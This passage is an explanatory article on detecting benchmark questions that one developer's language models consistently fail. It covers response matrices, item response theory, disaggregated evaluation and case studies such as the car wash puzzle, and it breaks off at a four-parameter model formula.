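# Benchmark questions that one developer's language models fail: finding and using failures that an average score hides

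## Benchmarks, response matrices and model families

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers and researchers use to compare language models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most comparisons rest on one figure per model, the share of questions it answered correctly. But two models can reach the same figure by getting different questions right, and sometimes one developer's models keep failing a group of questions that most other models of similar strength answer correctly. An average score hides such a group, so finding it requires each model's result on each question, along with a few ideas that come mostly from educational testing.

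### Questions, answer keys and accuracy

A benchmark question, or item, consists of the text that the model receives and an entry in the answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. GSM8K consists of school math word problems. A grader, usually a program, compares each of the model's answers with the key and marks it correct or incorrect. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly.

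An evaluator can score a multiple-choice question in several ways. One is to let the model write freely and extract its answer from the text. Another is to check which option the model assigns the highest probability, comparing either the letters A to D or the full wording of the options. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that these procedures can give the same model different patterns of right and wrong answers.

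Answer keys can also be wrong, questions can be ambiguous, and graders can misread good answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid. Correcting them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in one comparison. So few questions can move a model that far only when scores are very close, as they often are on mature benchmarks.

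The 2026 announcement *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because another sample would have given another score, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who tries to repair a model by training it on the benchmark's own questions raises its benchmark accuracy but perhaps not its generalized accuracy.

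### The response matrix

Every accuracy figure is calculated from a table of results called a response matrix. It has one row per model and one column per question, and each cell records whether the model got the question right. The invented example below has six models from three developers, A, B and C, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Accuracy |
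|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| C2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Share of models correct | 100% | 83% | 83% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 17% | |

The last column is what a leaderboard prints. On it A1 and B1 tie at 75%. Yet both of developer A's models fail questions 5 and 6, and all four of the others get them right, including B2 and C2, which score no better than A2 and worse than A1. The column averages don't give this away either. Question 7 has the same 67% as questions 5 and 6, but there the failures belong to two weaker models from different developers. Only the cells show the difference. (A table this small proves nothing, of course. Six models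 and eight questions will throw up patterns like this by luck.)

Real matrices are much larger. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists one with 48 models and 12,257 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Luo and colleagues' matrix has nearly 7.8 million cells, covering 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

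Real matrices are also messier than the toy table. Some have gaps. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, is only 88.8% full because the older models were never tested on the newer problems. In tests where a model works through a long task with tools, a row usually stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search files or run code, and a failure may come from either. A cell can also change when someone reruns the test, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. A repeated failure is therefore better evidence than a single zero. NIST gives an example with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables of data, the models' results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a good deal between questions. On judging whether an argument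 is logically valid, the results varied more for each question and less between questions.

Many developers and leaderboards publish average scores but not the response matrix. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to reporting a single exam average while withholding the evidence of how each question worked. They argue that nobody can tell from averages alone whether a rise in scores reflects better models, questions that have become too easy, or questions that leaked into the training data. They propose publishing results for each question and have started a public repository, OpenEval, to collect them.

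The rows need grouping as well as the columns. Here, a model family means models from one developer that share training data, a base model or methods, such as Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models. A base model is the product of the first and largest round of training, which developers then adapt into finished versions. The boundaries between families are not always clear, because different developers can build on the same base model, as OpenBuddy and Smaug both did with Meta's Llama 3.

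### Ability and easiness

A correct answer can mean that the model is strong or that the question is easy, and any fair comparison of families has to pull the two apart. Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, does this by giving each test-taker and each question a number of its own. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. In it, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability plus the question's easiness:

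$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's easiness. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is even, positive when it is better than even and negative when it is worse. Many authors write the formula in terms of difficulty, which is easiness with the sign reversed.

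If one model has ability 1 and a weaker one has ability 0, their log-odds of correctly answering a question of easiness 0.5 are 1.5 and 0.5, or chances of 82% and 62%. On a hard question of easiness −2, the chances fall to 27% and 12%. The gap in percentage points differs between the two questions, but the stronger model's odds are about 2.7 times the weaker model's on both, as they would be on any other question. Because this ratio is constant, an evaluator can compare two models without specifying a question. Adding a constant to every ability and subtracting it from every easiness changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention, and only differences between models or between questions are meaningful.

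The usual practice of reporting one average score already assumes the Rasch model, so the model is not an arbitrary choice. Truong and colleagues present the proof of a known theorem that supports this. A language model's answers must follow the Rasch model if its total score holds all the information they carry about its ability, and if answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed.

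Two sets of answers have the same total if they differ only in that one has question $j$ right and question $k$ wrong, and the other has $j$ wrong and $k$ right. If only the total bears on ability, neither set can be more typical of a strong model, so the ratio of their likelihoods must be the same at every level of ability. That ratio is the odds of getting $j$ right divided by the odds of getting $k$ right. The log-odds for any two questions must therefore differ by the same amount at every level of ability, and that amount is the difference in their easiness.

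One testable consequence of the theorem is that, under the Rasch model, no two questions can be negatively correlated across models. Truong and colleagues use departures from this to flag suspect questions, and human reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84% of the questions flagged across nine benchmarks. They also warn that a benchmark that draws on several distinct skills can produce negative correlations even when its questions are sound. A negative correlation can therefore come from a bad answer key or from a skill that some otherwise strong models lack, and someone has to read the question to find out which.

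In the Rasch model every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that restriction by giving each question a discrimination, a positive number $a_i$ that multiplies the sum:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_i(\theta_m + \beta_i)$$

With easiness 0 and discrimination 2, the two models above have chances of 88% and 50%. With discrimination 0.5, the chances are 62% and 50%, so the question barely distinguishes the models. Setting every discrimination to 1 gives the Rasch model. Letting discriminations differ is more realistic, but it follows from the theorem that the number of correct answers then no longer contains all the information about ability.

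Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to the same textbook reports that both versions fit AI benchmark data well. A good fit over a whole matrix can still leave systematic errors in a small part of it. Both versions also assume that all models fall in a single order, which matters a great deal for comparing families. If one model has higher ability than another, its predicted chance of a correct answer is higher on every question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, gives a counterexample, a model that is better than another at mathematics but worse at coding.

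OpenBuddy and Smaug, the two Llama 3 models, behave this way. Luo and colleagues found that the two models' totals differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, yet OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on a set of logic puzzles. No pair of ability values predicts both gaps.

The same thing happens in the toy table. A1 and B1 each have six correct answers, so the Rasch model assigns them equal ability and equal chances on question 5, but only B1 answered it correctly. One such miss means little, since the model predicts only chances. But if several of developer A's models kept missing many questions of that kind, ability and easiness could not explain it. When a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability, test designers call this differential item functioning, and they have spent decades looking for it in exams for people.

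### Where disaggregated evaluation came from

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results separately for different groups instead of as one average. Since 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration has required clinical trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender. The best-known example in AI is an audit of face-analysis software.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. They assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that lighter and darker skin and both sexes were well represented. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces and well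 over half of the errors.

Splitting the results by one property at a time would have understated the disparity. The gap between men and women was at most 20.6 percentage points and the gap between lighter and darker skin at most 19.2, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served combinations of the two reached 34.4. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that later work found the breakdown had pushed the three companies to address the disparities.

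In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed making such breakdowns routine. A model card is a one- or two-page document released with a model that describes its intended uses and measured performance. It should report performance separately for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible, because estimates from small groups are imprecise.

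Barocas and colleagues then set out the decisions that such an evaluation involves, from who conducts it to which groups it covers. Their example of how much an average can hide is a test set with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every case right in the large group and every case wrong in the small one still scores 90%.

Two of their points apply directly to benchmarks. First, they separate exploratory evaluations, which look for disparities and can suggest hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance. They judge most of the famous examples to be exploratory. Second, they insist on accounting for other factors that could produce the same gap. One tool they recommend is the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates several influences on a result at once. The Rasch model is a simple case of it. *Expanding the AI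 Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the report behind the NIST announcement, applies generalized linear mixed models to language-model benchmarks.

All of these works divided the people a system serves. A response matrix lets us divide the questions and the models instead, but controls are still needed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform unequally across groups whose cases differ, so a raw gap is weak evidence of a defect. On a benchmark, a misleading gap most likely comes from differences in overall strength. A family of small, cheap models will fail more questions of almost every kind than a family of large ones, so a low score on one group of questions may reflect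 only this general difference. The ability term in the Rasch model is meant to remove that difference before anyone compares families.

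## What a single accuracy figure leaves out

The ability term in the Rasch model accounts for differences in overall strength, but not for differences in which questions two equally strong models fail. An invented benchmark of 1,000 questions shows how large the second kind of difference can be without changing either model's score.

### Two families at 90%

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions share some property, such as needing three separate table lookups, and families X and Y typically perform as follows.

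| | The 40 questions in the cluster | The other 960 questions | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family X | 4 correct (10.0%) | 896 correct (93.3%) | 900 correct (90.0%) |
| Family Y | 36 correct (90.0%) | 864 correct (90.0%) | 900 correct (90.0%) |

X answers 32 more questions correctly than the other model outside the cluster and 32 fewer inside it, so both score 90.0%. If X did as well inside the cluster as outside it, it would get about 37 of the 40 questions there right and score about 93.3% overall.

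A cluster lowers the overall score by its share of the benchmark multiplied by the drop in accuracy inside it. For X, that is 4% of 83.3 points, or 3.3 points. A ten-question cluster with the same drop would lower the score by only 0.8 points. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of a wider population, the standard error of a 90% score is about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice the 0.8-point loss from the total.

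The tie also depends on the benchmark's mix of questions. If 1% of a user's questions are of the cluster type, X would be right 92.5% of the time and Y 90%. If the share is 20%, X falls to 76.7% and Y stays at 90%. The two families are equally accurate only when the share is 4%, as it is in the benchmark. The cluster also matters to X's developer, because one weakness that affects 4% of the questions causes 36 of X's 100 errors.

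### Why one number cannot express a cluster

Ranking language models by a single score is fair on every question only if the higher-ranked model is always more likely to answer correctly. This is guaranteed under one-ability statistical models, such as the Rasch model, because they put all language models in a single order that holds for every question.

X and Y have no such common order, because X is more likely to answer correctly outside the cluster and Y inside it. An ability scale that ranks X above Y is wrong about the cluster, one that ranks Y above X is wrong about the other 960 questions, and one that ties them is wrong about both. So a single number for each model can't express this pattern if a higher number always means a better chance of answering correctly.

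In log-odds, X is 0.44 ahead of Y outside the cluster and 4.39 behind inside it, but the Rasch model allows only one difference between them across all questions. An evaluator who fitted the model to X and Y alone would get equal abilities, because their totals are equal, and would predict 20 correct answers out of 40 in the cluster for each family. Both predictions would be off by 16.

An average score is a good estimate of how a model will do on a similar mix of questions, which is why leaderboard scores are useful. The better of two models need not do better on every question, just as the better of two students need not do better on every line of an exam. But the estimate doesn't extend to a different mix of questions. Adding more questions also evens out random misses, but not a model family's repeated failure on one kind of question.

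Some evaluation tools assume that a benchmark measures a single ability. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, estimates a model's full score from a small selection of questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that such methods cannot detect whether that ability mixes separate skills. An accurate estimate of the full score is therefore no evidence that clusters are absent.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the assumption of a single ability on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They compared how well six possible structures predicted answers held back from the fitting. They scored each structure by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guesswork). A single ability reached 0.90, while a separate ability for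 each benchmark reached 0.95, with or without a general ability added. The result counts against a single ability, but because each extra ability covers a whole benchmark, it doesn't show whether one ability is enough within a benchmark.

### Real models with nearly equal scores

OpenBuddy and Smaug, the two Llama 3 models whose totals differ by seven correct answers over 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions, come close to the invented tie, and each is ahead on a different task. Both developers started from Llama 3, which shows that later training can produce hidden differences even between models with the same base. Comparing one model from each of two families therefore can't show whether a gap is typical of the families or specific to those two models.

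The data that Luo and colleagues analysed include a more closely related pair, two variants of Mistral 7B whose names differ only in the final training method, CPO or RDPO. On 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names, the CPO model got 109 right and the RDPO model got 113. But the CPO model did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the RDPO model did about 35 points better when it was C. So even the average for a single task can hide a reversal, which here depends on the position of the right answer rather than the subject of the question.

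In Web of Lies, another BIG-Bench Hard task, a model must decide whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma got all the "no" questions right and all the "yes" questions wrong. From their accuracies alone, 49% and 51%, both models would appear to be guessing.

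For models with different bases, the clearest example is a version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model built on Llama 70B. Their totals are 14 questions apart, but exactly one of them is right on 2,158 questions. That count is weak evidence that the models have different strengths, because two models that each answered at random with 56% accuracy would differ in this way on about 2,800. The results for particular tasks are much better evidence. Phi scored 92.0% on adjective order against DeepSeek's 56.0%, and 21.6% on recognising geometric shapes against 55.6%. With 250 questions per task, sampling error cannot plausibly explain gaps of that size.

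Luo and colleagues picked these pairs from 1,348 models as illustrations, partly using maps that place models and questions in one space, so the pairs do not show how common such reversals are. Zheng and Yang (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They rescored five benchmarks on the questions where families differ least. On four of the five, 31% to 47% of near ties between families changed order.

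### How evenly a score reflects its parts

One response is to report a second number beside accuracy. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose HARMONY, which measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark. Their program first sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 groups, putting questions together when the model's predicted probabilities for the next words are similar. Each group $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the questions and an accuracy $a_i$, and $\mu$ is the overall accuracy. The program then calculates

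$$K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_iK_i}{\sum_j w_jK_j}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\log p_i$$

The factor $K_i$ is close to 1 when a group's accuracy is near the overall figure and close to 0 when it is far away, and $b$ sets the scale for that distance. Multiplying $K_i$ by the group's size and rescaling gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. HARMONY, $H$, is the entropy of those shares divided by the maximum possible entropy for $k$ groups. It is 1 when all the shares are equal and 0 when one group's share is 1.

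Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's topics, for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is mostly biology, so a model that is good at biology and weak at physics can get a misleadingly high score. They then removed questions that were too similar to one another, removing more where HARMONY was low. Accuracy barely changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY but changed significantly on those with low HARMONY. Larger Qwen and Llama models performed less evenly than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models performed more evenly.

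HARMONY is poor at detecting family-specific clusters, though. Suppose the program put the 40 cluster questions from the invented benchmark in one group and divided the other 960 equally among 19 groups. Y would have a HARMONY of 1.00, and X would have 0.98 despite failing nine-tenths of one group. If there were only two groups, of 40 and 960 questions, Y would get 0.24 even though it scores 90% in both, because the measure also penalises unequal group sizes. The program also groups the questions separately for each model, so two families' figures may be based on different groups. HARMONY is useful as a warning that a benchmark is lopsided, but finding X's problem still requires the results for individual questions.

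### The case for one general dimension

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is evidence against worrying about what a single accuracy figure leaves out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks on the same broad subject and still 0.68 for benchmarks on different ones.

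Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. Since one component accounts for so much of the variance, the rest may be mostly noise.

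Later studies have found that a single dimension explains even more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance to one factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, and three standard rules for deciding how many factors to keep all supported keeping just one.

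A single number leaves out a difference between model families that appears in Epoch AI's second component. This component gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all Claude models and the five at the other were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

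It is also weak evidence. The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. A colleague linked it to Claude after seeing the results, so that interpretation is more a hypothesis than a tested finding. Many models also had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from each model's five nearest neighbours. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are other Claude models, filling the gaps this way would by itself make Claude models look more alike.

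A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), gives the idea firmer support. Across most generations, Claude models did better on software engineering benchmarks than their general index predicted. They did worse than predicted on mathematics, but the gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a model family's weakness does not necessarily last.

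A dominant dimension also need not mean a single underlying ability. Epoch AI points out that the scores would look much the same if developers were improving many unrelated skills at once. Zhu found that the leading factor closely tracks release date, as expected when newer models are better at nearly everything. In the same data, three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis somewhat better than one overall index did. On four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, the three factors explained 81% of the variance and the index explained 77%. That advantage held for linear prediction methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, so it is suggestive at best.

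A more basic problem with the objection is that Epoch AI and Zhu analysed whole-benchmark scores. In a table of those scores, X and Y would each have a single entry of 90.0, so no analysis of the table could recover the cluster. A failure can also be important even if it accounts for little of the variance. If X supplied a fifth of the models, its failures in the cluster would involve less than 1% of the cells in the response matrix.

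In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) argue for one dimension at the level of individual questions, where the case is harder to dismiss. They analyzed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the leading components, about the same as in simulations where models had a single ability. Simulations with clearly separate subject abilities usually gave a higher figure. However, the models' rankings varied more between subjects than a single ability would predict, with a median correlation of 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the single-ability simulations.

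This is decent evidence that the subjects of Humanity's Last Exam do not correspond to separate abilities. But the questions in X's cluster were alike in needing three lookups, not in subject. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss factors that cut across subjects, and that 29 models were too few for a formal comparison of families.

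## What counts as a family-specific failure

To find a cluster like X's in real data, an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a failure belongs to a family. The simplest starting point is a single question, for which the evaluator needs the response matrix, a grouping of its rows into families and, ideally, several runs of every model.

### The definition

Suppose model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly in $x_{mi}$ of $n_{mi}$ runs. A family's success rate on the question is the average of its models' rates, and the figure to compare it with is the average of the other families' rates:

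$$p_f(i)=\frac{1}{|M_f|}\sum_{m\in M_f}\frac{x_{mi}}{n_{mi}},\qquad q_f(i)=\frac{1}{F-1}\sum_{g\neq f}p_g(i)$$

$M_f$ is the set of models in family $f$, $|M_f|$ is the number of models in that set, and $F$ is the number of families. Question $i$ is a family-specific failure for $f$ if $p_f(i)$ is at most 20%, $q_f(i)$ is at least 80%, and the models in $f$ have similar overall ability to the models they are compared with.

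These thresholds are illustrative. The lower one requires repeated failure, and the upper one gives some assurance that models of this strength can answer the question. A family at 55% where the others average 85% may also have a real weakness, but confirming it requires a statistical test.

Each outside family counts once because some developers release far more models than others. If one outside family has ten models that are right 95% of the time, and two others each have two models that are right half the time, the 14 models average 82%, which passes. The three families average 65%, which doesn't. Pooling the models would make a failure look specific to the family being tested when only one outside family does well. Averaging by family can also mislead. Four families at 100% and one at 0% average 80%, even though the family at 0% shares the failure.

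The models compared must have similar ability because a difference in ability alone can meet both thresholds. In the Rasch model, a model of ability −1.5 has an 18% chance of answering a question of easiness 0 correctly, while a model of ability 1.5 has an 82% chance. The scores used to match models should exclude the suspected questions. X and Y tied at 90.0% on the invented benchmark, but X scored 93.3% outside its cluster, so X should be compared with models slightly stronger than Y.

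### From one question to a cluster

A developer can learn little about what to repair from a single failed question. A cluster is a set of questions that share a describable property, where the same family's gap recurs on new questions with that property. A property is describable if someone who has never seen the results could use it to sort unseen questions. "Needs three table lookups" qualifies, but "the sort of thing X gets wrong" does not. The evaluator settles on the description, then writes or collects new questions that fit it and tests the same families again. Skipping this step is risky because almost any handful of failures has something in common if one looks long enough.

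Five other situations can pass for a family-specific failure. The rates here are invented.

| What is happening | Family X | Similar models elsewhere | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-specific failure | 10% | 90% | Try new questions of the same kind |
| Nearly all models fail | 10% | 15% | Test other families |
| Only weak models fail | 10% | 15%, but 90% for stronger models | Match models on ability |
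| One model fails | 0%, 100% and 100% | 90% | List each model separately |
| Chance miss | 0% in one run, 85% in ten | 90% | Run the question again |
| Wrong answer key | 10% | 90% | Read the question and the answers |

The top and bottom rows have the same rates, so no calculation on those rates can separate them.

### The car wash question

In February 2026 a puzzle spread online. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface. In a single run, 42 of them answered "walk", giving the short distance as their reason.

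Eight of Anthropic's nine models were among the 42, and someone who tested only those nine might have reported a blind spot in Claude. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. The last two columns are based on the scores from that second round.

| Developer | Models right in the single run | Success rate over ten runs | Average of the other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 of 9 | 11% | 22% |
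| OpenAI | 1 of 12 | 8% | 22% |
| Google | 3 of 8 | 45% | 18% |
| xAI | 2 of 4 | 45% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 2 of 3 | 13% | 21% |
| Meta (Llama) | 0 of 4 | 0% | 23% |
| Mistral | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 2 | 5% | 22% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 1 of 4 | 20% | 21% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 1 of 3 | 60% | 17% |
| MiniMax | 0 of 1 | 20% | 21% |

This is mostly a shared failure. Eight of the eleven developers score 20% or lower, but the average of the others never exceeds 23%, and the definition requires 80%. Only five models were right all ten times, and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive, so even people would have missed the 80% threshold.

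The second round also shows that a single run is weak evidence. Perplexity's models fell from 67% to 13%. Its Sonar model was right the first time for a bad reason, that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, and then got the next ten runs wrong. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and right in six of the next ten runs. If three models each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, all three will miss it in one run 0.8% of the time, or on average eight questions in a benchmark of 1,000. With five independent runs each, the chance that they get at most three of the 15 right is about one in a million.

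The failure recurs on new questions, as a cluster's should, but nearly every developer's models share it. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, has a category for unstated physical constraints, such as an object that must travel with its owner, and the models it tested averaged 40% there. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, each with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, hidden among irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. Wu and colleagues selected questions that a strong model failed, so the results exaggerate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Still, whichever developer is left out, the others average below 30% when each developer counts once. This kind of question therefore doesn't meet the definition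 as a whole, though individual questions in the set could.

The case for a family-specific failure is stronger among the leading models in Wunderlich's test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 always were. The question meets both thresholds on those five models. But adding GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten, raises OpenAI's success rate to 23%, and adding the leading models from Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek lowers the average for other developers' models to 73%. Wunderlich also used each provider's default settings, which may differ in how much the model reasons before answering. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 without it.

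Tests of later models haven't settled the matter. Opper has since built a service in which several models answer a question and then debate it. In one session, the newer GPT-5.5 chose walking, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 chose driving. When the car wash was only two feet away, however, five of six models initially chose to walk, including Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 may have a weakness that its rivals have mostly lost, but one model and one run per wording can't establish that. The original question is also no longer a clean test, since one answer in another Opper session cited the published test and named models that pass it.

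Model families also have to be tested under the same conditions. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never right with a bare prompt but was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with that instruction alone, but 0% or 30% when the instruction was inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products. An evaluator could therefore create a large gap between families just by giving them different prompts.

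The scoring method can also affect which models appear to fail. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared how strongly seven models favoured each answer across six phrasings, with the car wash 100 metres away. Six models favoured walking every time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, the correct answer, every time, although it had been right in only one of ten runs in Wunderlich's test.

### Failures that gather on one wording

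In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how far a failure carries over to a reworded question. They wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, some with pictures, in 136 sets of four. Each set has an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. They call these sets "families", but the word doesn't refer to a developer's models here. They ran 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic six times on every prompt.

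For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the sets with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts. A model that lacked the ability a set requires should have trouble with all four. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In 83 of the 122 sets that at least two models failed, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs, compared with 11 failures in 324 runs for the other three prompts together.

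So one failed question is weak evidence that models fail that kind of question, even when the failure is perfectly repeatable. An evaluator who found that spatial variant while testing only one developer's models could have mistaken it for a stable weakness in spatial reasoning, when something about one prompt caused the failure in all three developers' models.

The results also include weak-model and single-model failures. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure. The five smallest models, which come from all three developers, accounted for 111 of them, and GPT-6 Luna alone accounted for 48. Comparing Luna with full-sized Claude and Gemini models would therefore make a weakness that is mainly due to size look like one specific to OpenAI.

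Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.2 are a fairer comparison, with single-run accuracies of 92.5% and 93.4%. Hydrogen got all four prompts right in all four runs of each on 47.9% of the vision sets, and Fable did so on 62.4%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 66.7%, so the gap isn't common to Google's models. Refusals were family-specific, since only Anthropic's models refused any prompts, but they made up just 3% of all failed runs.

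Comparisons of how much models' failures overlap must also account for ability. Wu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of questions that both models fail by the number that at least one fails. Weaker models overlapped most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. They attribute this partly to how developers trained the models. But two models that each fail 90% of questions at random would overlap by 82%, and two that each fail half would overlap by 33%. Opus 4.7 avoided the most traps, so its low overlap could be due to its ability alone.

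A benchmark's selection of questions can favour some model families. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven existing models (three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) failed it. A question that only Claude models fail therefore had more chances of being included than one that only GPT models fail. Most of the 18 models they then tested were newer than the questions, but if weaknesses carry over between generations, the selection could still favour OpenAI's models.

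### Wrong answer keys

A faulty question can produce the same results as a family-specific failure. In one GSM8K question that Truong and colleagues examined, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself writes its prices with cents. If only one developer's models habitually wrote whole-dollar prices with cents, they would all fail and everyone else's would pass. Such faults can be common. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions in the results the researchers used were faulty, 28 of them because of the grading.

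A faulty question can even reward models for misunderstanding it. One prompt in a safety benchmark asks in mock-Australian slang for a story about a scheming "bird" (a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong keys with a four-parameter model:

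$$p_{mi}=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m+\beta_i)}}$$

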